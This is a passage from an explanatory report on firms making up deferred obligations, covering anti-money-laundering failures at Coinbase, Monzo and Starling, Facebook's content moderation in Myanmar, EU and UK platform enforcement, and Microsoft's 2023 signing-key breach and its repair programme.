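The late reviews led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, or about one for every 11,000 transactions that the software had not fully checked. The rate is low partly because the other 16 rules had been working all along. The low rate also fits the comparison between a skipped check and an option, since most of the missed checks would have found nothing. The reports covered suspected ransomware, drug trafficking and child sexual exploitation, among other crimes, and some arrived more than three years after the transaction.

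The Central Bank of Ireland warned in *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) that failing to report without delay can seriously hinder efforts to detect, disrupt and prosecute crime. In one New York case, in spring 2021, a fraudster opened a Coinbase account in a company's name, moved more than $150 million into it from the company's bank account, converted the money to cryptocurrency and sent it off the platform, all in a single day. Coinbase learned of this six days later from the company's bank and helped the police, whose investigation eventually recovered the money. Recovery would probably have been much less likely after three years.

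A late report can still be useful. A blockchain keeps a permanent record of payments, so investigators can trace old payments, and they may learn from an exchange's report whose account was behind them. That could support a case against someone they already suspect. The late reviews also led Coinbase Europe to remove some customers, but those customers had kept their access for longer than they should have.

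The Central Bank could not say whether any of the reported transactions involved a crime, so it is hard to judge how useful the reports were. But reports become less useful as transactions age, so the order of review matters. Coinbase planned to start with the transactions it considered riskiest, but that phase was due to end in January 2024, when even the newest affected transactions were more than 20 months old.

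### Monzo's long repair

Monzo, an app-based British bank, grew from about 250,000 customers in early 2017 to 5.8 million by February 2022. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed its controls in November 2017 and told Monzo that it had seen little evidence of the bank trying to understand what new customers wanted their accounts for. Monzo replied in January 2018 that it was taking appropriate action. But according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the bank still was not collecting this information in August 2020, although staff had repeatedly raised the problem and a 2019 internal report had called it a "regulatory breach".

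Monzo justified asking for so little by pointing to an early internal review, partly based on small samples, which had concluded that customers' behaviour and their links to suspicious people were better signs of crime than checks at sign-up alone. The bank therefore relied heavily on monitoring transactions afterwards. In early 2019 it also stopped requiring personal customers to pass an address check, which it considered a poor guide to criminality. Some customers later gave Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street as their address. The check seems to have been of some use, since 47 per cent of the customers Monzo considered higher risk had failed it, compared with about 20 per cent of its current-account customers.

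But monitoring works much better when a bank knows what to expect from a customer, because a large transfer may be normal for one person and strange for another. Monzo's reviewers also lacked guidance. In the first half of 2019 they marked 45 per cent of alerts "undecided". An independent reviewer later examined 30 cases that staff had not taken further and disagreed with the outcome of 14.

In August 2020, the FCA required Monzo to appoint that reviewer and barred it from opening new accounts for high-risk customers, whom the regulator defined with 19 detailed criteria. Monzo could still take on other customers, and did so quickly.

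Monzo also kept accepting high-risk customers, and by June 2022 it had opened 26,325 accounts for them in breach of the restriction. It separately estimated that it may have accepted 34,262 high-risk customers because it had left out some required controls or applied them to incorrect information. That estimate appears to be the source of the "over 34,000" in the FCA's public summary. The two figures may overlap, so they cannot be added.

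Human error and technical flaws both contributed to the breaches. Monzo told the FCA in February 2021 that it had found no systemic problem, but a fuller internal review that year uncovered more breaches. A law firm then found that some key employees had not known about the restriction, and that it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for applying it. Monzo was therefore adding to its backlog of unsuitable customers during the repair programme meant to clear it.

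The programme still achieved a lot. By early 2022 Monzo had reviewed 217,000 existing customers and ended its relationship with 44,163 of them, about one in five. It also reviewed 449 high-risk business customers and removed 326. It verified the identities of about 19,000 owners and controllers of business customers, whom it had not checked when the accounts opened. Late checks can also help customers. Monzo reviewed 461 people it had labelled as politically exposed, a group that includes senior officials and can attract closer scrutiny, and removed the label from 145 who had never met the definition.

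In August 2024 the independent reviewer reported that Monzo had fully met all but one of the reviewer's recommendations, and the bank met the last in November. The FCA lifted the restriction on 26 February 2025, four and a half years after imposing it and more than seven years after its first warning. Of these cases, Monzo came closest to making up all the checks it had skipped, because it covered existing as well as new customers and someone outside the bank tested the work. But Monzo was looking for particular risk factors, so it reviewed 217,000 customers, less than 5 per cent of the total.

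The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025. The accounts affected by Monzo's breaches of the restriction had earned it about £4.5 million, and a penalty based on that revenue came to only £805,250. The FCA added £10 million, before the settlement discount, reasoning that such breaches are hard to detect and that a small penalty might lead firms to decide that growth was worth more than obeying the restriction.

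### Starling repeats the pattern

Starling, another British app-based bank, agreed to a similar restriction in 2021 and also broke it. The FCA fined the bank £29 million in October 2024, finding that it had opened more than 54,000 accounts for 49,000 high-risk customers between September 2021 and November 2023. In January 2023, Starling had also discovered that its software had been checking customers against only a fraction of the official sanctions list since 2017. Its chairman, David Sproul, apologised and said the bank had invested heavily to put things right.

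Starling's numbers are larger than Monzo's, and it broke its restriction after Monzo had begun reporting breaches to the same regulator. The main difference is that the FCA fined Monzo after the independent reviewer had confirmed its repairs, but fined Starling while its repair programmes were still under way. Starling's fine is therefore little evidence of whether it eventually completed them. Monzo's fine was the FCA's tenth in four years against a bank for weak controls against financial crime.

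### Synapse fails before its records are repaired

A company can only finish the checks it skipped if it survives long enough. Synapse, an American company, connected financial apps to banks. The banks held many customers' money in pooled accounts, and Synapse's records were supposed to show how much belonged to each person, so someone had to compare those records regularly with the banks' balances and resolve any differences.

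Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024 with the records still in disarray. In May, more than 100,000 people lost access to their money. The court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, estimated that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed. Synapse and its main partner, Evolve Bank & Trust, blamed each other. Evolve later paid for an attempt to reconstruct the accounts, but some savers were offered only a tiny part of their balances.

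Coinbase and Monzo were profitable or growing, so they could pay for staff, auditors and years of review. Synapse had almost no money left for this work when it became most urgent, and the people who had built its systems were leaving. Savers, most of whom had probably never heard of Synapse, bore most of the cost. This is a version of Shavell's problem of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, but Synapse also could not pay to find out how large the harm was.

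### When regulators drop the case

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating as an exchange, broker and clearing agency without registering. Coinbase replied that it listed only assets it had reasonably strong grounds to think were not securities. It also complained in its 2023 annual report that many foreign rivals had ignored the rules without penalty and offered popular products that Coinbase could not.

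In March 2024 a federal judge largely refused to dismiss the SEC's suit against Coinbase (Fortune, 2025). But the SEC dropped the suit in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and in the following months it also dropped cases against Kraken and Binance, two other large exchanges. The SEC said its decision on Coinbase was meant to help it reform its approach to crypto and did not reflect a view on the merits.

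Vermont was one of the states that had brought related cases over Coinbase's staking service, which pays customers for committing their crypto to help run a blockchain. The Vermont Department of Financial Regulation's *Order Rescinding Show Cause Order* (2025) withdrew the state's earlier order requiring Coinbase to answer the allegations. It did so "without prejudice", so Vermont can bring the case again, whereas the SEC gave up its claims against Coinbase permanently.

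Whether these count as cancelled obligations depends on whether Coinbase had to register. The crypto industry argued that decades-old securities law did not fit the new assets. Judges in parallel cases disagreed, and no court gave a final answer in Coinbase's case. There was a deferral only if the SEC was right, in which case Coinbase had operated for years without oversight that the law required, and the government withdrew its demand before the company had met it.

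Dropping the securities cases did not remove the duty to check customers and monitor their transactions, which was much less open to dispute. In 2025 New York also settled with Paxos, which issues digital tokens tied to the dollar. The state alleged that Paxos had weak customer checks and had failed to act on warnings about Binance, its business partner. According to Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures*, an outside firm had traced $1.6 billion in transactions by illicit actors through Binance, while compliance managers at Paxos kept assuring their colleagues that Binance had a reasonable compliance programme.

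## Did social media companies build the moderation they had put off?

Social media companies let people publish first and check the posts afterwards, if at all. Moderation means comparing posts with a platform's rules and removing or hiding those that break them. The law specified what Coinbase and Monzo had to check, but for years Facebook's duty to moderate came mostly from its own promises. Its published rules banned attacking ethnic groups with "violent or dehumanising speech", and it invited users to report posts that broke this rule. No regulator counted the reports that nobody read properly, so the evidence about this backlog comes mainly from journalists, campaigners and the companies themselves.

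### Facebook in Myanmar

According to Reuters' August 2018 investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014, a contractor in Dublin, and a second started in early 2015. Facebook also sent posts from Myanmar to an outsourced team in Manila, whose reviewers at first spoke no Burmese. One recalled telling Facebook, "I don't know the language." The company's software also struggled with Burmese script, so Facebook relied heavily on users to report hateful posts, and it often sent those reports to reviewers who could not read Burmese.

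In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred and had responded slowly and ineffectively. The mission did not determine how much of the violence resulted from Facebook posts, and it called for an independent investigation of that question. UN investigators later studied 10,000 posts from 43 Facebook pages and concluded that coordinated hate campaigns were part of a strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya before and during the attacks.

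Facebook paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess the platform's effect on human rights in Myanmar. BSR kept editorial control of the report, *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which concluded that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Facebook (2018) agreed. Some news outlets treated this as a confession, but *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the report "anodyne" and argued that its findings were much milder than the coverage suggested.

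By then Facebook was hiring quickly. It had about 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers in June 2018 and 99 by November. In the third quarter of that year it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hateful content in Myanmar and found 63 per cent of them before any user reported them, up from 13 per cent in late 2017.

Facebook had 60 reviewers for 18 million active users in Myanmar, or one for every 300,000 users. Its worldwide ratio that summer was almost the same, with about 7,500 reviewers for 2.2 billion users. Ten months after the army's campaign began, the company had therefore brought Myanmar roughly up to its global average, although the country was one of the most dangerous places it operated in.

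The new reviewers had not cleared the old material either. In August 2018, Reuters journalists found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims (*Facebook says it was too slow to fight hate speech in Myanmar*). Some had been up for as long as six years.

The Rohingya have received very little redress from Facebook. Amnesty International reported in 2022 that refugees had asked the company to fund a $1 million education project in the camps in Bangladesh, and that it had refused, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy. Refugees also sued for $150 billion in California in 2021, but a federal court dismissed the case. Facebook preserved data from 2018 and later began giving it to the UN investigators, which may help convict some of those responsible for the attacks.

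### Testing Facebook's moderation in 2026

The campaign group Human Rights Myanmar has since tested what Facebook built. For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), researchers collected 232 public Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026. They chose posts hateful enough that international human rights law would allow or require governments to restrict them, and more than half attacked the Rohingya. They watched each post for a month, reported those still online, then appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

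| Stage | Posts removed at this stage | Posts still online |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 232 |
| After a month without intervention | 132 | 100 |
| After the researchers' reports | 3 | 97 |
| After their appeals | 13 | 84 |

The removals in the first row suggest progress since 2014, though users may have deleted some of the 132 posts themselves. No equivalent test from 2014 or 2017 exists for comparison. The researchers also chose their posts by searching for them, so the percentages do not apply to all hate speech in Myanmar. They left out the most dangerous posts, which they reported immediately instead of waiting a month.

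Facebook once relied on user reports, but it rejected 89 of the 100 that the researchers sent. It rejected most of these after exactly 96 or 120 hours, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The timing of its decisions to remove posts showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suspects that Facebook may automatically reject reports that reach a deadline, to stop the queue from growing, although processing in batches could also explain the timing. If Human Rights Myanmar is right, Facebook only appears to have made up the moderation it put off, because it records decisions on these reports without anyone having examined the posts.

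The typical case took ten and a half days to go through both stages. People see most posts soon after publication, so even a successful appeal came too late to prevent much of the harm.

### The build-up after 2016

Facebook expanded moderation beyond Myanmar after the 2016 US election, when Russian operatives used the platform to try to influence voters. In late 2017 it had about 10,000 people working on safety and security, and it promised to double that within a year. By the end of 2018 it had 30,000, about half of whom reviewed content. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company, by then called Meta, had about 40,000 people doing this work and had spent more than $20 billion on it since 2016.

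Meta does not break these totals down by country. They include engineers and a large number of contractors, many of whom had little job security. Reuters reported that those who reviewed posts from Myanmar typically had one-year contracts and had to keep their client's identity secret.

The expansion seems to have worked, at least on average. Facebook estimates how often people see hate speech by checking a sample of what they view. Its estimate fell from 10 or 11 views in every 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 to about three a year later. But Facebook set both the rules and the method for measuring the results, and a worldwide average can improve while the problem gets worse in a small country.

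Moderation also differs from Monzo's repair programme because the work never ends. A bank that has verified an old customer can mostly leave the file alone, whereas a platform receives new posts every second. The platform therefore has to keep paying for moderation, which makes it an obvious target when managers want to save money.

### Two privacy orders against Facebook

Facebook's record on privacy helps show how much a legal order adds to a promise. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. In August 2012 the FTC finalised an order requiring Facebook to stop misleading people about privacy, set up a privacy programme and pay an outside assessor to examine it every two years for 20 years.

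In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken this order almost from the start. Apps could collect data about the people who installed them and about those people's friends. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice warning users about this. In April 2014 it announced that apps would no longer be able to collect friends' data, but it let existing apps keep collecting it for at least another year. During that year, Facebook made up the postponed oversight only for new apps and exempted the apps that already held the most data.

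The outside assessments did not stop any of this. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively between early 2015 and early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data about its users through an app. Paying for the required assessments allowed Facebook to show that it had carried out that part of the order, but the assessments did not give the FTC the information it most needed.

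Facebook settled with the FTC in 2019 for $5 billion, the largest privacy penalty the agency had imposed. A second order required the company to review the privacy of each new or changed product before release, and required Zuckerberg to personally certify compliance every quarter. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 and had more than 3,000 people working on it. In May 2023, the FTC alleged that Meta had broken the second order as well, partly because an independent assessor had found gaps in the programme. Meta called the accusation a political stunt.

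If the FTC's allegations are right, the company did little to comply with the first order. It clearly did much more work under the second, but only after seven years, a public scandal and a penalty equal to almost a quarter of its profit for the previous year.

### The cuts at Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he renamed X, in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, later used its legal powers to make the company disclose how its safety staffing had changed. According to the company's figures in the regulator's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, trust and safety staff had shrunk by a third worldwide, and the number of moderators the company employed directly had fallen by more than half. Information Age reported that the number of safety engineers, who build the tools that moderators use, fell from 279 to 55 by May 2023. In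 all, 1,213 trust and safety workers had left, including contractors, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk's X tells watchdog it has shed 1,000 'safety' staff*.

X also restored thousands of accounts it had banned. Julie Inman Grant, the Australian commissioner and a former Twitter employee, argued that reinstating these people while cutting the staff who dealt with them created a "perfect storm". X acknowledged that its responses to reports of hateful content had slowed by 20 per cent for public posts and 75 per cent for private messages.

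Musk said he changed course because Twitter was losing money and because he believed its previous managers had suppressed lawful opinions. Both reasons are serious, since a bankrupt platform cannot moderate posts and Twitter had made some widely criticised decisions to remove them. But the cuts went well beyond what was needed to restore lawful opinions, because safety engineers also work on spam, fraud and child abuse.

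Daniel Hickey and colleagues found in *X under Musk's leadership* (PLOS ONE, 2025) that the weekly rate of posts containing hate speech was about 50 per cent higher from the takeover to June 2023 than in the preceding months. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the staff cuts from the effects of the restored accounts or of new users who expected a more permissive site.

### Meta's change of course

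In January 2025 Meta announced changes under the slogan "more speech, fewer mistakes". It ended its independent fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Its software would now look mainly for illegal and very serious material, such as terrorism and child exploitation. For lesser breaches, the company would usually wait for someone to report a post.

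Meta mainly argued that it had been removing too many harmless posts. In December 2024 it was removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. People who lose a post or an account to a faulty filter are also harmed, and they often get no explanation. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) still lists unjustified account bans among the company's unsolved problems.

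Fact-checkers replied that they had only rated posts and that Meta had decided what to do about them. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, criticised the company for hastily announcing changes that cut back oversight. The Board also objected that Meta had not said publicly whether it had first assessed how the changes would affect human rights.

The effect on removals was large. These are the figures that Human Rights Myanmar took from Meta's own transparency reports on Facebook:

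| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Removals for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share Meta found before a user report | 98% | 71–81% |
| Removals for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share Meta found before a user report | 95% | 66–74% |

Combined removals fell from 23.7 million to 3.9 million. Almost all of the drop came from posts that Meta used to find by itself. Removals that began with a user's report rose from about 0.8 million to between 0.9 and 1.3 million, which offset only a tiny part of the drop.

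Meta's own error estimate suggests that most of the removals Facebook stopped making would have been correct under the old rules. If two in ten of the 23.7 million removals were mistakes, Facebook wrongly removed about 4.7 million posts. It removed 19.8 million fewer posts a year later, so even if it avoided all of those mistakes, it also left up about 15 million posts that it would previously have been right to remove. This calculation is rough, because people may have posted less of this material and the error rate for these two categories may have been higher than average. It also doesn't show whether the old rules were too strict.

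The company's early measurements were more reassuring. Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Harmful content rose modestly over the same period, with violent and graphic content on Facebook going from six or seven views in every 10,000 to about nine, and bullying rising slightly. But outsiders have become less able to check such figures. Facebook once promised regular independent assessments of its enforcement reports but appears to have published only one, and it now issues the reports every six months instead of every three.

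When a platform's duty to moderate comes from its own promise, its owner can lawfully reduce that duty by changing the promise. Meanwhile, European legislators had begun to make some moderation compulsory.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. They must make it easy to report illegal content and to appeal against moderation decisions. Every year they must also assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

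By 6 November 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines: €120 million on X, and €200 million and €550 million on the shopping sites Temu and AliExpress, respectively. It fined X for misleading "verified" badges, poor information about advertising and refusing to give researchers access to public data. After more than three years, the Commission had not fined any social network for failing to moderate what people posted.

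Meta and TikTok have faced repeated investigations without a fine. The European Commission has issued four sets of preliminary findings against Meta and five against TikTok, most recently telling TikTok to change a video feed that can draw users into a "rabbit hole" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). A preliminary finding is an accusation, and the company can reply before the Commission decides.

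The investigations have still led Meta to promise an easier way to report illegal content in the EU. Users there needed 11 to 20 clicks to file a report, and some saw messages suggesting that they consult a lawyer first. Meta has promised to cut this to two clicks and remove the discouraging language, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission made the promise legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry it out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta will have a compliant reporting form about three and a half years after the law first required one, and will have avoided a fine. An easier form is only useful if someone examines the reports, and the Myanmar test gives some reason to doubt that this will happen.

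The annual risk assessments are closer to the paperwork that Facebook produced under its first privacy order. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements, which had appeared on European screens billions of times. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that Meta had identified this risk in its first four annual assessments and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged. If the Commission confirms this, Meta reported the same risk every year without doing enough to reduce it.

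Other companies' assessments were no better. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, notes that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own site. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". According to the review, these cases suggest that regulators have started to test the quality of the assessments. That is encouraging, although regulators had accepted several years of assessments before they started.

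Part of the delay is political. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, a commentary written before the first fine, blamed both the law's complexity and trade negotiations between Europe and the United States. Political pressure has since grown. President Trump called X's fine censorship, and the US government imposed sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law. X appealed the fine in February 2026, and in September the US government announced that it would join the case on X's side (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

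X is nevertheless changing some of the practices the Commission objected to. It renamed its "verified" users "premium", and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to give researchers better access to data. X has six months to carry out the plan and must undergo an independent audit, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The separate investigation into Grok was still open in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law against sexual images of children, we should expect little of them on more disputed content.

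### Britain's uncollected fines

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Ofcom has mostly fined small pornography sites and forums so far, but it has begun to examine larger companies. In October 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instants, a new Instagram feature, before launching it. The law had required such assessments for well over a year by then, so any failure would be a new deferral rather than one left over from before the law.

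Ofcom can impose a fine more easily than it can collect one. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that fines are particularly hard to recover from foreign sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it, but only while the site is still breaking its duties. An operator can therefore add age checks or block British visitors, then ignore the fine for its earlier breaches. This gives such operators little reason to comply on time, though they still have a reason to comply eventually. Ofcom wants the power to seek a blocking order solely because a fine is unpaid.

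### The American trials

The United States has no general law requiring platforms to moderate. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers for young people and their families have tried to get around it by suing over product design, such as endless feeds, and over what the companies knew.

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Jury selection began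 in October for a second trial, against Meta and Snap (Law360, *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*). Thousands of similar cases are pending, so these early trials matter mostly as a guide to what the others are worth.

In a bigger case, 29 states accused Meta of illegally collecting children's data, and four of them went to trial in August with further claims under their consumer protection laws (Bansal 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to keep children hooked even though its own researchers had warned of the harm. If this is true, Meta could not claim the kind of ignorance Collingridge described.

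Before the trial, the states estimated the possible penalty at $1.4 trillion and Meta estimated it at $4 million. The judge called the first figure "unreasonable" and the second "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360, *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*). The two sides soon settled for $17.1 billion, and she approved the deal the same month (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The settlement is more than three times the FTC's 2019 penalty and about 17 times the three European fines combined. American lawsuits have therefore cost Meta far more than European regulation has, even though Europe has much stricter rules. Even after paying for past harm, a company still has to change its product to stop causing more.

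### How late the duties came, and where they apply

Facebook passed 100 million users in August 2008. Germany was the first large democracy to impose a broad legal duty on social networks to deal with illegal posts, and others took much longer.

| Place | When a broad moderation duty took effect | Years after Facebook reached 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | January 2018 | 9 |
| European Union | August 2023 | 15 |
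| United Kingdom | March 2025 | 17 |
| United States | No general federal duty | – |

The gap is shorter for some narrower duties. US law has restricted the collection of data from children under 13 since 2000, before Facebook existed, so the states' claim about children's data concerned a rule Meta had always had to follow.

Legal protection also depends on where a user lives. Meta will cut its reporting form to two clicks for people in the EU. People in Myanmar have no comparable regulator to complain to. Facebook also publishes its enforcement figures only as worldwide totals, so nobody outside the company can tell how many posts it removes in Myanmar.

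Social media companies have long spent the most on moderation in the countries that scrutinize them most closely. The New York Times reported in 2021 that, according to internal documents, Facebook had devoted 87 per cent of its budget for identifying misinformation to the United States, where only a small minority of its users live. Facebook said the figure was incomplete because it left out outside fact-checkers, many of whom worked in other countries. European law may reinforce this pattern. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, including Maltese, which about half a million people speak. No such rule covers Burmese, Amharic or most other languages used on these platforms.

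## How much of the cloud's missing security was put in place later?

Cloud computing means renting storage and software that run in a provider's data centre. The provider and the customer share responsibility for security. Roughly, the provider protects the buildings, the hardware, its own software and the system that checks who is signing in, while the customer decides who may open which files. A customer can do its share perfectly and still lose its data because of a mistake by the provider, whose work it usually can't inspect.

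### The key that Microsoft did not retire

When someone signs in to an online email account, the provider issues a token, a small piece of data that identifies the person to the mail servers. The provider signs each token with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and read other people's mail without a password, so careful providers replace their keys often.

Microsoft had automated key replacement for its business customers and meant to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not yet done so. It replaced the consumer keys by hand, infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. One key from 2016 was due to be retired in March 2021 but stayed valid, and Microsoft had no automatic alert to warn staff about its age. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024)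 by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts that the US government had set up to investigate serious computer break-ins.

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used the 2016 key to forge tokens. The tokens should have worked only for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software let them open business and government mailboxes too. The group broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

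State Department staff discovered the theft on 15 June, before Microsoft did, through an alert they had written themselves. The alert used a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence, so an agency on a cheaper one could not have set up the same alert. Microsoft made its premium logs more widely available that September, according to TechTarget.

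Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June. By 3 July it had also fixed the software error and replaced its other signing keys. It had put off replacing the consumer keys for more than two years. Its engineers drew up 46 hypotheses about how the thieves had got the key, but the company lacked the logs to work out which was right.

Customers did not know this for some time. In September 2023 Microsoft published a blog post saying that the key had probably leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the post in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it.

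Microsoft's obligation to retire the key came from its own schedule and from selling email to governments, which implied that its sign-in system could tell users from impostors. No law had set a retirement date. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The strongest evidence for this came from Microsoft's competitors. Investigators have linked the same hackers to a 2009 attack on Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google responded by rebuilding its sign-in system to record the tokens it issued, where possible, so that it could recognise forgeries. It also automated key replacement where it could. Amazon and Oracle used other designs that limited what a thief could do with a stolen credential. Microsoft had 14 years' warning and its rivals had shown what to do, so it could not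 claim the early ignorance described in the Collingridge dilemma.

### Microsoft's repair programme

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. In its report, the Board then urged the company's leaders to publish a plan with dates, and to consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "Do Security" when it conflicted with another priority. Microsoft says that by April 2025 the programme had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

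The programme has 28 objectives. The table combines the April 2025 figures with those in Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

| Microsoft's own rating | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached target | – | – | 3 |
| Nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The rest | 12 | 11 | 10, if the total is still 28 |

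By July 2026, two years and eight months after the launch, Microsoft had finished about one in nine objectives. The number with at least "significant progress" had risen from 16 to 18 in 15 months, but the categories are broad, so an objective can advance a long way without changing category.

Microsoft moved fastest on the gap that the hackers had used. By September 2024 it had moved the signing keys for both consumer and business accounts into special hardware and automated their replacement. That was three and a half years after the 2016 key should have been retired. Improving how tokens were checked took longer. The 2023 theft had depended on software that failed to check tokens properly, and Microsoft wanted all its applications to use the same well-tested software instead. In April 2025, 90 per cent of the tokens that its business sign-in system issued for Microsoft's own applications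 went through this standard software, and by November, according to Microsoft, more than 94 per cent did. The remaining few per cent still matter because an attacker needs only one application that accepts a forged token.

Progress on logs was slower still. By November 2025, 72 per cent of Microsoft's services fully complied with its standard format for security logs. The company requires services to keep these logs for at least two years. For signing keys, the Board had asked providers to keep records covering a key's whole working life and at least two years afterwards, which would have meant about nine years of logs for the 2016 key. Microsoft now replaces keys automatically, so each key has a shorter life and the difference between the two periods is smaller.

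The programme covers systems that were already running. By April 2025, Microsoft had removed 6.3 million unused tenants, which are separate customer or team areas within its cloud. By July 2026, it had cut off public access to more than 732,000 of its resources, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Phishing-resistant sign-in, which defeats fake login pages, protected 99.97 per cent of user and device combinations at the company. If Microsoft finishes the remaining objectives, the programme will come much closer to adding all the missing security than to protecting only new products.

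But Microsoft chose the objectives itself, decides what counts as significant progress, and says the objectives "might shift over time" as threats change. Some of that flexibility is sensible, since a target from 2023 may be useless against an attacker in 2026, but it also makes an objective Microsoft has met hard to tell from one it has redefined. Microsoft's handling of the crash-file story is a reason not to rely on its word alone.

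One figure, which Microsoft deserves credit for publishing, got slightly worse. The company fixed cloud vulnerabilities within its shortened deadline 73 per cent of the time in April 2025 and 72 per cent in November. It says it was covering more vulnerabilities by November, which may well explain the fall.

People who served on the Board have mostly praised the effort. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote of "significant effort by Microsoft to eliminate tech debt", although in April 2024 the programme was only five months old. There is no regular inspection by anyone outside the company. The Board had recommended that CISA, the US agency for civilian cyber defence, check each year which safeguards the large providers had in place and publish the results, along with the name of any provider that refused to answer.

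### An earlier security drive

Nadella's instruction was almost identical to one that Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, had given 22 years earlier. In 2002 Gates emailed the whole workforce to say that when they faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Cyber Safety Review Board quoted the email at length and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos".

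The Board did not say when the drift began, and the 2002 drive may have worked well for years. Microsoft built its cloud business afterwards, partly on older systems. The consumer sign-in system that failed in 2023 was more than 20 years old. So even if the present programme meets every target, the company could fall behind again once its managers' attention moves elsewhere. Microsoft has tried to guard against this by making security part of every employee's performance review.

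### What became of the Review Board

The Trump administration dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025, before the Board could see whether Microsoft followed its advice. The Board had completed three reviews and was working on a fourth, about Chinese break-ins at American telecommunications companies. The dismissal memo, which also covered other advisory committees, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*.

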